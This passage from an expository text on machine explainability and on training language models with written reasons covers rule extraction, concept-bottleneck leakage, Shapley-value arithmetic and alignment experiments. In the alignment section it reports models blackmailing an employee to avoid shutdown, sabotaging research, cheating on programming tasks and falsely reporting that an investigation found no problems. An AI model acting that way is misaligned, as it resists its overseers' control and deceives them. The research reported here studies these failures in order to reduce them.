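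MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, although hand-written rules still run in much business and government software. The idea of using the same principles to make a decision and to explain it has also survived. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) apply it to an imaginary hospital robot. The robot might calculate that it could save more lives later if it left a dying patient now and recharged its battery. They propose explicit, ranked principles that would rule this out and could also be used to explain what the robot did.

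### From rules to a network and back

In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik tried to translate in both directions. Their system, KBANN, turned rules into a neural network, trained the network on data and then extracted revised rules. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes the first step. Each condition of a rule becomes a link with weight 4, or −4 if the condition must be false. The network adds up the weights of the conditions that hold and subtracts a bias of (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. The function 1/(1 + e^−x) then turns the result, x, into an output between 0 and 1.

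The rule "refuse if the applicant has missed payments and high debt, unless the payments fell during a hospital stay" requires two conditions to be true, so the bias is 6.

| Missed payments | High debt | Hospital stay | Sum of weights | Sum minus bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |

The network now makes the same decisions as the rule. KBANN also adds links with weights near zero for facts that the rule doesn't mention, so that the network can learn to use them. Suppose training on the bank's records moves the weights for missed payments and high debt to 6.0 and 6.2, raises the weight for a short job history from near zero to 6.1, and brings the bias to 9. Suppose also that borrowers who had been in hospital defaulted as often as everyone else, so the weight for a hospital stay shrinks to −0.1.

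To get a rule back, the extraction method groups similar weights, replaces each with its group's average and drops groups that make no difference to the result. It then readjusts the biases. Here, three weights of 6.1 remain. One alone is below the threshold of 9, but any two add up to 12.2, so the new rule is "refuse if at least two of these hold: missed payments, high debt, short job history".

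Anyone can read and dispute that rule. But training kept only what helped to predict defaults, so the exception for hospital stays has disappeared. The bank may have included that exception because it seemed unfair to blame people for payments they missed while ill, whether or not they were likely to default.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested the method on two problems in genetics. One was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The textbook rules they began with recognised none of 53 promoters. After training, the extracted rules classified new examples about as accurately as the network. The other problem was to find splice junctions, where cells cut superfluous DNA out of a sequence. The extracted rules did slightly better than the network on this problem. They think extraction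 removed small weights that fitted chance patterns in the training data.

They also found that the rules and the network gave the same answer on 93% of the splice-junction training examples. The rules matched the network in 95% of the cases it got right, but in only 31% of those it got wrong. The rules therefore described splice junctions well but did not account for most of the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

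Nine rules replaced a promoter network of 3,000 links, whereas an older extraction method produced 322 rules for the same problem. Towell and Shavlik call their own rules "somewhat murky", and some still require arithmetic. One multiplies the number of matches with a DNA pattern by 3.8, adds and subtracts similar terms for two other patterns, and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Even so, the rules revealed that training had made the network ignore the textbook conditions about the twist of the DNA helix, which suggests that these conditions matter less than biologists had supposed.

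Starting from human reasons could also hurt learning. In tests on an artificial problem, Towell and Shavlik corrupted the initial rules in 15 ways, and in seven cases the network could not learn its training examples. A network without initial rules reliably learned the problem from 47% of the data.

Researchers still extract rules from networks, now often as decision trees, which reach a conclusion through a series of simple tests. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that lets people query such a tree about incomplete cases. A lender could enter an applicant's missed payments, leave the debt blank and ask which amounts of debt would lead to approval. When the tree stands in for a more complex model, the answers are only as good as the tree's match to that model.

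### Concept bottlenecks

KBANN's extraction method relied on the assumption that training does not change what the network's units mean, so a unit that began as "missed payments" can keep that name. Towell and Shavlik found that this assumption usually held. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck, a design in which training itself ties the units to their names.

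To build a system from concepts, people first choose a list of concepts and label the training examples with them. One network then learns to score each concept, and a second learns to make the decision from the scores alone. For a loan, the first network might take raw bank transactions and output scores for "missed payments" and "high debt", and the second would predict the risk from those scores. A loan officer who saw that the debt score was wrong could correct it and rerun the second network.

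Koh and colleagues tried this on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape, and on knee X-rays for grading arthritis. The models predicted the concepts well and performed comparably to ordinary networks on the tasks themselves. However, the bird labels were flawed because every bird of a species had the same concept labels, even if a feature was not visible in the photograph. A network could therefore predict wing colour well by recognising the species first, which reverses the intended order of reasoning.

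*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares two ways of training the two networks. In independent training, the first network learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to make the decision from the true concept labels. In joint training, both learn together from a combined error, so the first network also changes to improve the final decision.

### Leakage

Joint training can lead the first network to encode information in a score beyond the concept the score is named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that people in one district default more often. The network might give indebted applicants from that district a debt score of 0.97 and other indebted applicants 0.93. A loan officer would read both scores as "high debt", but the second network could use the gap to treat the two groups differently.

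Anita Mahinpei and colleagues gave an example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "4" and "5". The data contained no fours or fives, so the concepts should have been useless, but the model's scores for them still helped to predict the answer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar experiment with artificial data whose concept labels had no bearing on the right answer. A model that used the exact scores was still highly accurate. When the experimenters rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level expected by chance.

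These were extreme cases, but leakage also affects models with sensible concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues, used the bird and X-ray data and found that jointly trained models encode information about the answer beyond the concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also notes that correcting a score to its true value may make the decision less accurate, because it removes the hidden information.

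A common measure of leakage compares a score with the true concept label. *CBM-Bench* (2026) gives it as

leakage = max(0, I(score; answer)/H(answer) − I(label; answer)/H(answer))

where H is the uncertainty about the answer and I is the part of it that the score or label removes. If the true debt labels remove 20% of the uncertainty about default and the model's debt scores remove 35%, the leakage is 0.15. Not all of that need be illegitimate. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of the bird data, points out that scores may reflect real visual evidence that yes-or-no labels miss. Similarly, a higher debt score might simply mean a larger debt.

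*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that models with independently trained concepts and rounded scores cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues thought that even rounded scores might leak. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. If the first network wrongly reports high debt mostly for people from one district, its errors pass on information about the district even when every score is 0 or 1.

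Other remedies change the design of the model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence one another and the decision, and reports less leakage as a result. The bird study removed differences in the size of the internal vectors the model uses to calculate its scores. Accuracy fell sharply, which indicates that much of the model's success came from information in those sizes rather than from the concepts.

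A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, running each once. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that are more flexible scored about twice that. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so there is little reason for information to leak through them.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harder test, retraining each model after shuffling the concept labels among the training examples so that they carry no information about the image or the answer. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. An existing design that doesn't use human concept labels showed strong leakage.

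Not everyone wants to eliminate leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that forcing a model to decide from the concepts alone can make it substantially less accurate. The list of concepts may be incomplete. The choice is then between a less accurate model and one that decides only partly from its stated concepts. A bank could look for the missing concept and add it, but if the concept turned out to be the applicant's district, the bank might prefer the less accurate model.

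### Training a model to output a reason

IBM researchers proposed a simpler approach, in which a model learns to produce explanations from examples. *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) adds a reason to the decision in each training example, so a label might be "refuse, too much existing debt". The method treats each combination of decision and reason as a separate category, which any ordinary classifier can learn to predict. The program then splits the predicted category into a decision and a reason.

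They first tried it on noughts and crosses, using 4,520 board positions. Four rules supplied both the best move and the reason for it, such as winning or blocking the opponent. The network chose the right move in 97.4% of test positions and gave both the right move and the right reason in 96.3%. When trained without reasons, it had chosen the right move 96.5% of the time, so learning the reasons did not reduce its accuracy.

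The second test used about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. The data contained no reasons, so the researchers generated them from two short rules that predicted repayment with 72% accuracy. Where a rule disagreed with what a borrower had done, they changed the record to fit the rule. The classifier then predicted the reasons with 99.4% accuracy. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that their way of generating the data may have inflated this figure. The result shows that a classifier can relearn two simple rules, but not that it can give good reasons for real repayment behaviour.

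The reason is a second prediction. In the loan example, a supervisor could label every refusal "missed payments" or every refusal "high debt". Models trained on the two sets of labels would refuse the same people and give different reasons. Both reasons would be plausible, and the training would provide no evidence about which fact mattered more to the decision. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that their method tries to reproduce a human expert's reasoning rather than probe the model's.

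That can still be useful, because the bank would have a complete list of the reasons it might give, which a regulator could inspect in advance, and its staff might notice a biased decision when they tried to write down a reason for it. IBM later included TED in its free collection of explanation software. Language models trained on written principles raise the same doubt about whether the stated reason determined the decision.

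### The case for models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She made the case in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main objection to explanation tools is that a simplified account of a model must be wrong somewhere, and users usually can't tell where. For example, Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules agreed with the network 93% of the time but rarely shared its errors. Rudin proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when a readable one performs equally well.

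Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, readable models are often as accurate as others when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table. Many different models tend to predict such data about equally well, and one of them is likely to be simple. Her best-known example uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and is about as accurate as a commercial tool that courts use.

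Lending offers some support, because the two rules in IBM's credit experiment, with three conditions each, won the credit-scoring company FICO's 2018 competition for explainable models. In the genetics experiments, a standard method that learns rules directly from data did about as well as the neural network on splice junctions but significantly worse on promoters. A bank therefore has to try a readable model on its own data to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose. Rudin accepts that building a good readable model can take considerable skill and effort, and that companies can earn more from models they keep secret.

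The other objection is that a rule explains a decision only if people understand its inputs. They can understand a rule about debt, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel would explain nothing. For photographs, sound and text, someone has to choose meaningful inputs by hand or train a network to find them. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The explanation for identifying a bird can then be that its head looks like the head in a certain training photograph. Her group found such networks about as accurate as opaque ones on bird photographs. But a network still calculates the similarity, and Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression too slight for people to notice could change which parts the network treated as similar.

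Tables can hide the same problem. Both winning credit rules include a minimum value for "ExternalRiskEstimate", a risk score that another system calculated. An applicant could read the whole rule, learn that her score was 68 when she needed 70, and still not know what she had done to get a 68.

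## Experiments in training language models on written reasons

Language models can learn from reasons written in ordinary sentences rather than as if-then rules or labelled concepts, but someone still has to turn the sentences into training data. The methods for doing this differ in how much of the original reason they preserve.

### From principles to training examples

In the early 2020s, developers commonly trained chat models on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, often tens of thousands of them, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The chat model then learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that nobody can summarise the combined effect of so many ratings. They replaced the harm ratings with about ten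 written principles.

The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then had the model criticise its own answer, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hacking. They repeated the critique and revision several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the request and the final revision. In a second stage, this model wrote pairs of answers to harmful requests, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair using one of the principles. Those choices replaced human ratings of harm in reinforcement learning. People who compared the results found the new models less harmful than earlier ones that were equally helpful.

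The training examples contained neither the principles nor the critiques. They included the point about privacy only because the revised answer happened to repeat it. A bank that used this method for lending would give its principles to whoever labels the loans, then train its model on the labels.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for training a model on the content of the company's safety policy. OpenAI used it for o1, a model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Engineers began with a reasoning model that had no safety training. They put the relevant part of the policy in front of each request and collected the model's answers, along with chains of thought that referred to the policy. A grading model that could read the policy filtered out the poor examples. The engineers then deleted the policy from the requests and trained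 the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with the same grading model.

In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how a pornography site could take payments that police couldn't trace. The model decoded the message, cited the policy's rule against helping people break the law, and refused. OpenAI found that o1 resisted such tricks better than its predecessor GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. A model can cite the right rule and still refuse for a different reason, so researchers test separately whether written reasoning is faithful.

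### Anthropic's case for explaining the rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it calls "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and uses it in training. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it gives Claude considerations to weigh and argues for them. For instance, it says Claude should for now put human oversight above its own broader ethical judgement. It argues that training is still unreliable, so any given model may have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to notice and correct them.

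Askell and colleagues favour explaining rules instead of just imposing them, both because Claude is capable enough to use judgement, as a senior professional does, and because models apply explained rules better in new situations. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. Several groups have run experiments that bear on the prediction that training with explained rules works better in new situations.

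### Training on actions and training on explanations

Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional workplace scenarios. In one, a model that handles email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of such behaviour.

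They first generated about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in. Training on these lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then generated new examples with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to reject deception, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant again resisted every temptation, but it more often discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these examples lowered the rate to about 3%.

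This is the most direct evidence that training on explanations adds something beyond training on actions alone, but the two sets of examples differ in more than their explanations. In an excerpt from the second set, the assistant also decides to document the problem openly and object through proper channels. Some of the improvement may come from better conduct in the examples. A cleaner experiment would keep every action word for word and change only the explanations.

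In another set of examples, a user describes a dilemma of their own, such as whether to get around some form of oversight for a reasonable purpose, and the assistant gives considered advice without facing any temptation itself. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of temptation examples, reducing the rate of misconduct to about 1%. The quality of the advice mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, the rate was 19%.

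The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the temptation examples. It hardly ever used blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

### Training on documents about values

Developers can also add reasons earlier, by training a model on documents before it learns to chat. Kutasov and colleagues did this with texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written with blackmail in mind. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories include their characters' reasons for acting, but Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

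Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents describing a Gemini with certain good traits, and on chats in which Gemini displays them. They then tested it in situations unlike the training chats. In one, Gemini played a therapist, and another model played a client who pressed it over many turns to agree with the client's delusions. Training on the chats improved results in all four kinds of test, and training on the documents improved them in most. However, early versions trained on the documents could list the traits when asked but did not reliably act on them.

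The team also had a failure in which the model learned an action without the reason for it. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was too vague to answer. Each training example was sensible, but nearly all of them called for a clarifying question, so the model learned to ask one every time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

A larger experiment found no lasting benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of a model similar to its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, including why they avoided the alternative. Another was trained on as many documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and the third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked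 as expected. When they worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that could only be passed by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made AI safety a more prominent topic for the model.

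The result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's, since OpenAI's documents were about invented AIs rather than the model's own principles, and Anthropic followed its documents with further training on good conduct. But it counts against the idea that reading about good reasons is enough.

### Training on self-serving rules

Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, studied how training data that favours breaking norms affects a model's justifications. They took rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from a public dataset built partly on Reddit discussions, and had a language model write an opposite rule and action for each. They trained one copy of each of three small models on the original rules and another on the reversed ones. The models then had to choose an action in each of 100 dilemmas and justify it. In some, a personal assistant discovers a secret that its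 user is keeping from a partner. In others, a human resources system finds that favouritism decided an appointment.

Two researchers classified a sample of the justifications without knowing which model had written them. For the original LLaMA model, 40% were based on safety rules and another 40% on moral principles. After training on the reversed rules, 85% were based on self-interest, typically protecting someone's reputation. In one case the model chose to report that an investigation had found no problems, to avoid "reputational damage". The figure for self-interest was about 65% for Pixtral, which also produced a good deal of incoherent text. Qwen changed less, and about 70% of its justifications were still based on moral principles.

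These percentages are based on about 20 responses per condition. It is also unclear how harmful the actions were, because keeping a secret counts as the safe choice in the design but as the harmful one in the discussion of the results. The change in the justifications is easier to establish and has a fairly simple explanation. The reversed rules were full of self-interested language, and the models reproduced it.

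Instructions could also undo the effect. When Nguyen and colleagues added a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) in favour of honesty and fairness, every version of LLaMA gave moral justifications every time. With an opposite prompt, the original LLaMA appealed to self-interest in 85% of cases, as often as the version trained on the reversed rules. A stable motive should be harder to change with a prompt, so these justifications probably don't reflect one.

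### Telling a reason from a habit

If a model behaves better after training on written reasons, the text had an effect, but the model may not be deciding for those reasons. It may have picked up a more cautious manner, learned to recognise tests, or formed a habit that usually leads to the decision the reasons support.

Suppose a bank trains two language models on the same past decisions. It tells one that the bank avoids loans that would ruin the borrower, and the other that it avoids loans that would lose money. Both reasons lead to the same decision for most applicants, so the bank can't distinguish the models by their overall accuracy. It can distinguish them by testing both on an applicant who would pay penalty fees for years without ever defaulting, since the loan would ruin her but make money for the bank.

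*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes an experiment set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. One version of a 110-billion-parameter model trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, and another trained on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crew. Both versions then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew. The documents determined what each version learned from these examples. When the charter and the price favoured different crews in new cases, the first version followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

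The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter, the first version followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so interviews alone would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would apply parts of the charter that the examples never demonstrated. Training on the documents raised compliance with those parts from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the documents described those parts without worked cases. In another test, which used a different model and reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted the charter in its chain of thought and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

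Documents did give some protection in another setting. The same researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a model trains on documents about its intended values and then on examples of good conduct. In tests like Anthropic's workplace scenarios, the model trained on both misbehaved 6% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the examples alone. When 2% of the examples were reversed, the rates rose to 31% and 65%.

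Even the clerk that followed the charter 90% of the time may only have learned to favour crews with little recent work. A stricter test would remove the reason and leave the familiar facts in place. Suppose a new law cancels the debts of anyone who defaults, at the lender's expense, and an applicant has both missed payments and high debt. Lending to her may now cost the bank money, but it can't ruin her. A model that turns such people down to spare them ruin should approve the loan if it knows about the law. A model that protects the bank's money would still refuse, and so would one that had only learned to reject applicants with missed payments and high debt. The bank should also give the case to a model trained on the same decisions without the written reason. If that model approved the loan too, the written reason would not explain the first model's approval.

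## Mathematical results on scoring inputs as reasons

Someone who wants to know why a trained model refused an applicant can run it again on altered applications and see what changes. The most widely used explanation tools do something like this systematically and turn the results into a score for each input or a suggested change. Exact formulas define these scores, so mathematicians can prove what people can and can't learn from them. In the loan example, the refused applicant has both missed payments and high debt (m = d = 1), and her scores are easy to calculate by hand.

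### Fitting a simple formula to nearby cases

LIME, one of the tools that Babic and Cohen call insincere, generates many altered versions of an application and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to versions that closely resemble the original, and then looks for a simple formula g that minimises

Σ w(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]² + penalty

Here f is the model, z stands for each altered version in turn, w(z) is its weight, and the penalty grows with the complexity of g. Usually g is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its coefficients are the scores.

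The loan example has only four possible applications. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the best-fitting formula is 0.4m + 0.3d. It puts the applicant's risk at 0.7 instead of 0.8 and is off by 0.1 in each of the other three cases. If each difference from the applicant instead cuts a case's weight to a quarter, the scores rise to 0.52 for missed payments and 0.42 for debt. The new formula is almost exact for the applicant but predicts a risk of about −0.16 for someone with neither problem. The more the weights favour the closest cases, the nearer the scores come to 0.6 and 0.5, the effects of removing one problem and leaving the other. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give less similar cases before LIME can produce a score.

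A weighted sum also can't express how inputs depend on each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a person who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. The person would accept that it was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings. Separate scores for legs and wings cannot describe that belief accurately.

### Sharing out the risk with Shapley values

SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers adapted this formula to models. The inputs take the place of the members, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, which is the case or population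 the tool compares the applicant with.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in a group S keep the applicant's values and all the others take their values from the baseline. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. One gets the same result by switching the inputs from baseline to applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each input makes.

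This is the only formula that has all four of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. Two inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal scores. An input that makes no difference to any group gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Kumar and colleagues note that game theorists themselves have called the last property "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the rest. The formula gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen v, which also sets the baseline.

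Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with someone who has neither mark. Then v is simply the predicted risk of the four kinds of applicant. Suppose instead that the bank compares her with a population in which 80% of people have missed payments and 10% have high debt, independently of each other. The four groups of people then make up 18%, 72%, 2% and 8% of the population, and their average risk is

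0.18 × 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.302

If missed payments stay at the applicant's value and only debt varies, the average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. If debt stays at the applicant's value and only missed payments vary, the average is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68.

| Inputs kept at the applicant's values | v, compared with someone who has neither mark | v, compared with the population |
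|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.302 |
| missed payments | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| high debt | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| both | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each score is the average of two changes, one for each possible order. Against someone with neither mark, missed payments get ½ × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.40 and debt gets ½ × (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.30. Against the population, missed payments get ½ × (0.048 + 0.12) = 0.084 and debt gets ½ × (0.378 + 0.45) = 0.414.

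The order has reversed, although the model and the applicant are the same. Most people in the population have missed payments too, so missed payments do little to set the applicant apart. The formula for p doesn't determine which comparison is right, so whoever produces the explanation has to choose one. A bank that wanted to draw attention away from one of the two facts could choose the comparison that does so. Kumar and colleagues also note that an average may not correspond to any case that could occur. No applicant in this example can have a risk of 0.302, so it is odd to ask why this applicant's risk is 0.8 and not 0.302.

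Even the sign of a score can depend on the population. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs x₁ − x₂² and a person for whom x₂ is 4. If x₂ ranges evenly from 2 to 5 in the population, the Shapley score of x₂ is −3. If it ranges evenly from 2 to 8, the score is +12. In both cases, raising x₂ would lower the person's output.

Exact scores are also slow to compute. With 20 inputs there are more than a million groups, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the calculation is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case. SHAP therefore usually estimates the scores from samples of groups and past cases. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), this sampling is one reason the tool can give several explanations of the same decision.

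### Following a path from the baseline

Integrated gradients, a method often applied to neural networks, replaces the separate switches with a gradual change. It moves from a baseline x′ to the actual input x in tiny steps. At each step it measures the slope, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes, and then it adds up the results:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

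The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The loan example requires pretending that an applicant can have a fraction of a mark. The slope for missed payments is 0.2 + 0.4d, which averages 0.4 as d rises steadily from 0 to 1. The slope for debt is 0.1 + 0.4m, which averages 0.3 as m does the same. These averages equal the Shapley scores for the same baseline.

The two methods agree here because the only interaction in the model is a simple product. If that product were md² instead, integrated gradients would give a third of it to missed payments and two thirds to debt, while Shapley's formula would still divide it equally.

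The straight path is another choice. If missed payments changed completely before debt began to change, they would get a score of 0.2 and debt would get 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the path as one of five such choices, along with the baseline, the meaning of a missing input, the set of nearby cases, and the rule for passing scores back through a network's layers.

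### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation does not divide the risk at all. Ideally, the change it describes is the smallest one that would have flipped the decision. State and colleagues give the formula that Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + distance(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output. The search raises λ as far as possible, so that missing the desired output becomes very costly, and the distance keeps the change small.

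Two answers are correct for the refused applicant, because removing either problem alone brings her risk below the threshold (to 0.2 without the missed payments, or to 0.3 without the high debt). If the bank gives her only one, it leaves out an equally decisive fact. The bank could break the tie with a distance measure that treats some facts as harder to change than others, but someone has to choose that measure.

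### The same score for opposite models

People often use scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' overall survival. The paper's main theorem concerns such inferences. It covers every method that meets two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference from the baseline, and if the model is just a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not.

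The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes values further away. It also requires a class of possible models flexible enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The loan example doesn't meet these requirements, because each of its inputs has only two values.

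A model that predicts risk from the amount of debt alone illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the applicant owes 20,000 euros, the baseline is a person with no debt, and the model predicts 0.8 for the applicant and 0.1 for the baseline. With a single input, the score has to be the whole difference, 0.7, in any model that fits these figures. In one such model, risk climbs steadily with debt, so paying off 1,000 euros would lower the applicant's risk to 0.765. In another, risk climbs to 0.9 at 18,000 euros and then falls by 0.05 for every further 1,000, so paying off 1,000 euros would raise her risk to 0.85.

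Conversely, two models can behave identically near the applicant but have different scores for debt. A third model could match the first one between 18,000 and 22,000 euros but predict a risk of 0.6 for someone with no debt. Its score for debt would be 0.2, although a small repayment would have exactly the same effect as in the first model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that changing a model in this way, far from the applicant, can always produce any chosen score. For several inputs, they construct a model that depends on only one of them and apply the same reasoning.

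It follows that no rule for reading the scores can be reliable for all such models. Suppose a user has a rule for telling from the scores whether paying off debt would lower the risk. The rule has a worst case among the models where paying off debt would lower the risk, and another among the models where it would not. By the theorem, the rule's chances of being right in these two cases add up to at most 100%, which the user could match by tossing a coin.

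This result concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for the models that training actually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. They prove that for a simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. In their tests on neural networks trained on real data, SHAP and integrated gradients mostly did little better than guessing.

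They think questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered. For a small enough change, the model's slope at the applicant's own values gives the right answer. For larger changes, one can run the model on many altered inputs and, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, calculate how many runs are enough. In their example, a user wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model's reading of an X-ray, and about 20,000 runs detect an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. By the same formula, a single pixel would need about five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary together.

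This theorem does not cover counterfactual explanations, but Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a related result that does. They compare all models of some type that make the same prediction for an applicant with the subset that would also give her the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the subset can produce fewer patterns of decisions about other, randomly chosen people than the full set can.

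By this standard, Shapley scores are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. A counterfactual typically shows the decision for only one altered application, and a sufficiently complicated model can decide differently on a nearly identical one. Both kinds of explanation become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions whose output can't change too steeply. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only models that are already simple allow useful explanations of this kind for every case. This is close to Rudin's argument for readable models, except that here the limits on the model make the explanations useful.

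### Inputs that carry the same information

In the loan calculation, missed payments and debt were independent in the population. In practice, inputs are often correlated, and one then has to decide what it means to leave an input out. Suppose the bank adds the applicant's district as a third input. Everyone with high debt lives in one district, nobody else lives there, and the formula for p does not use the district.

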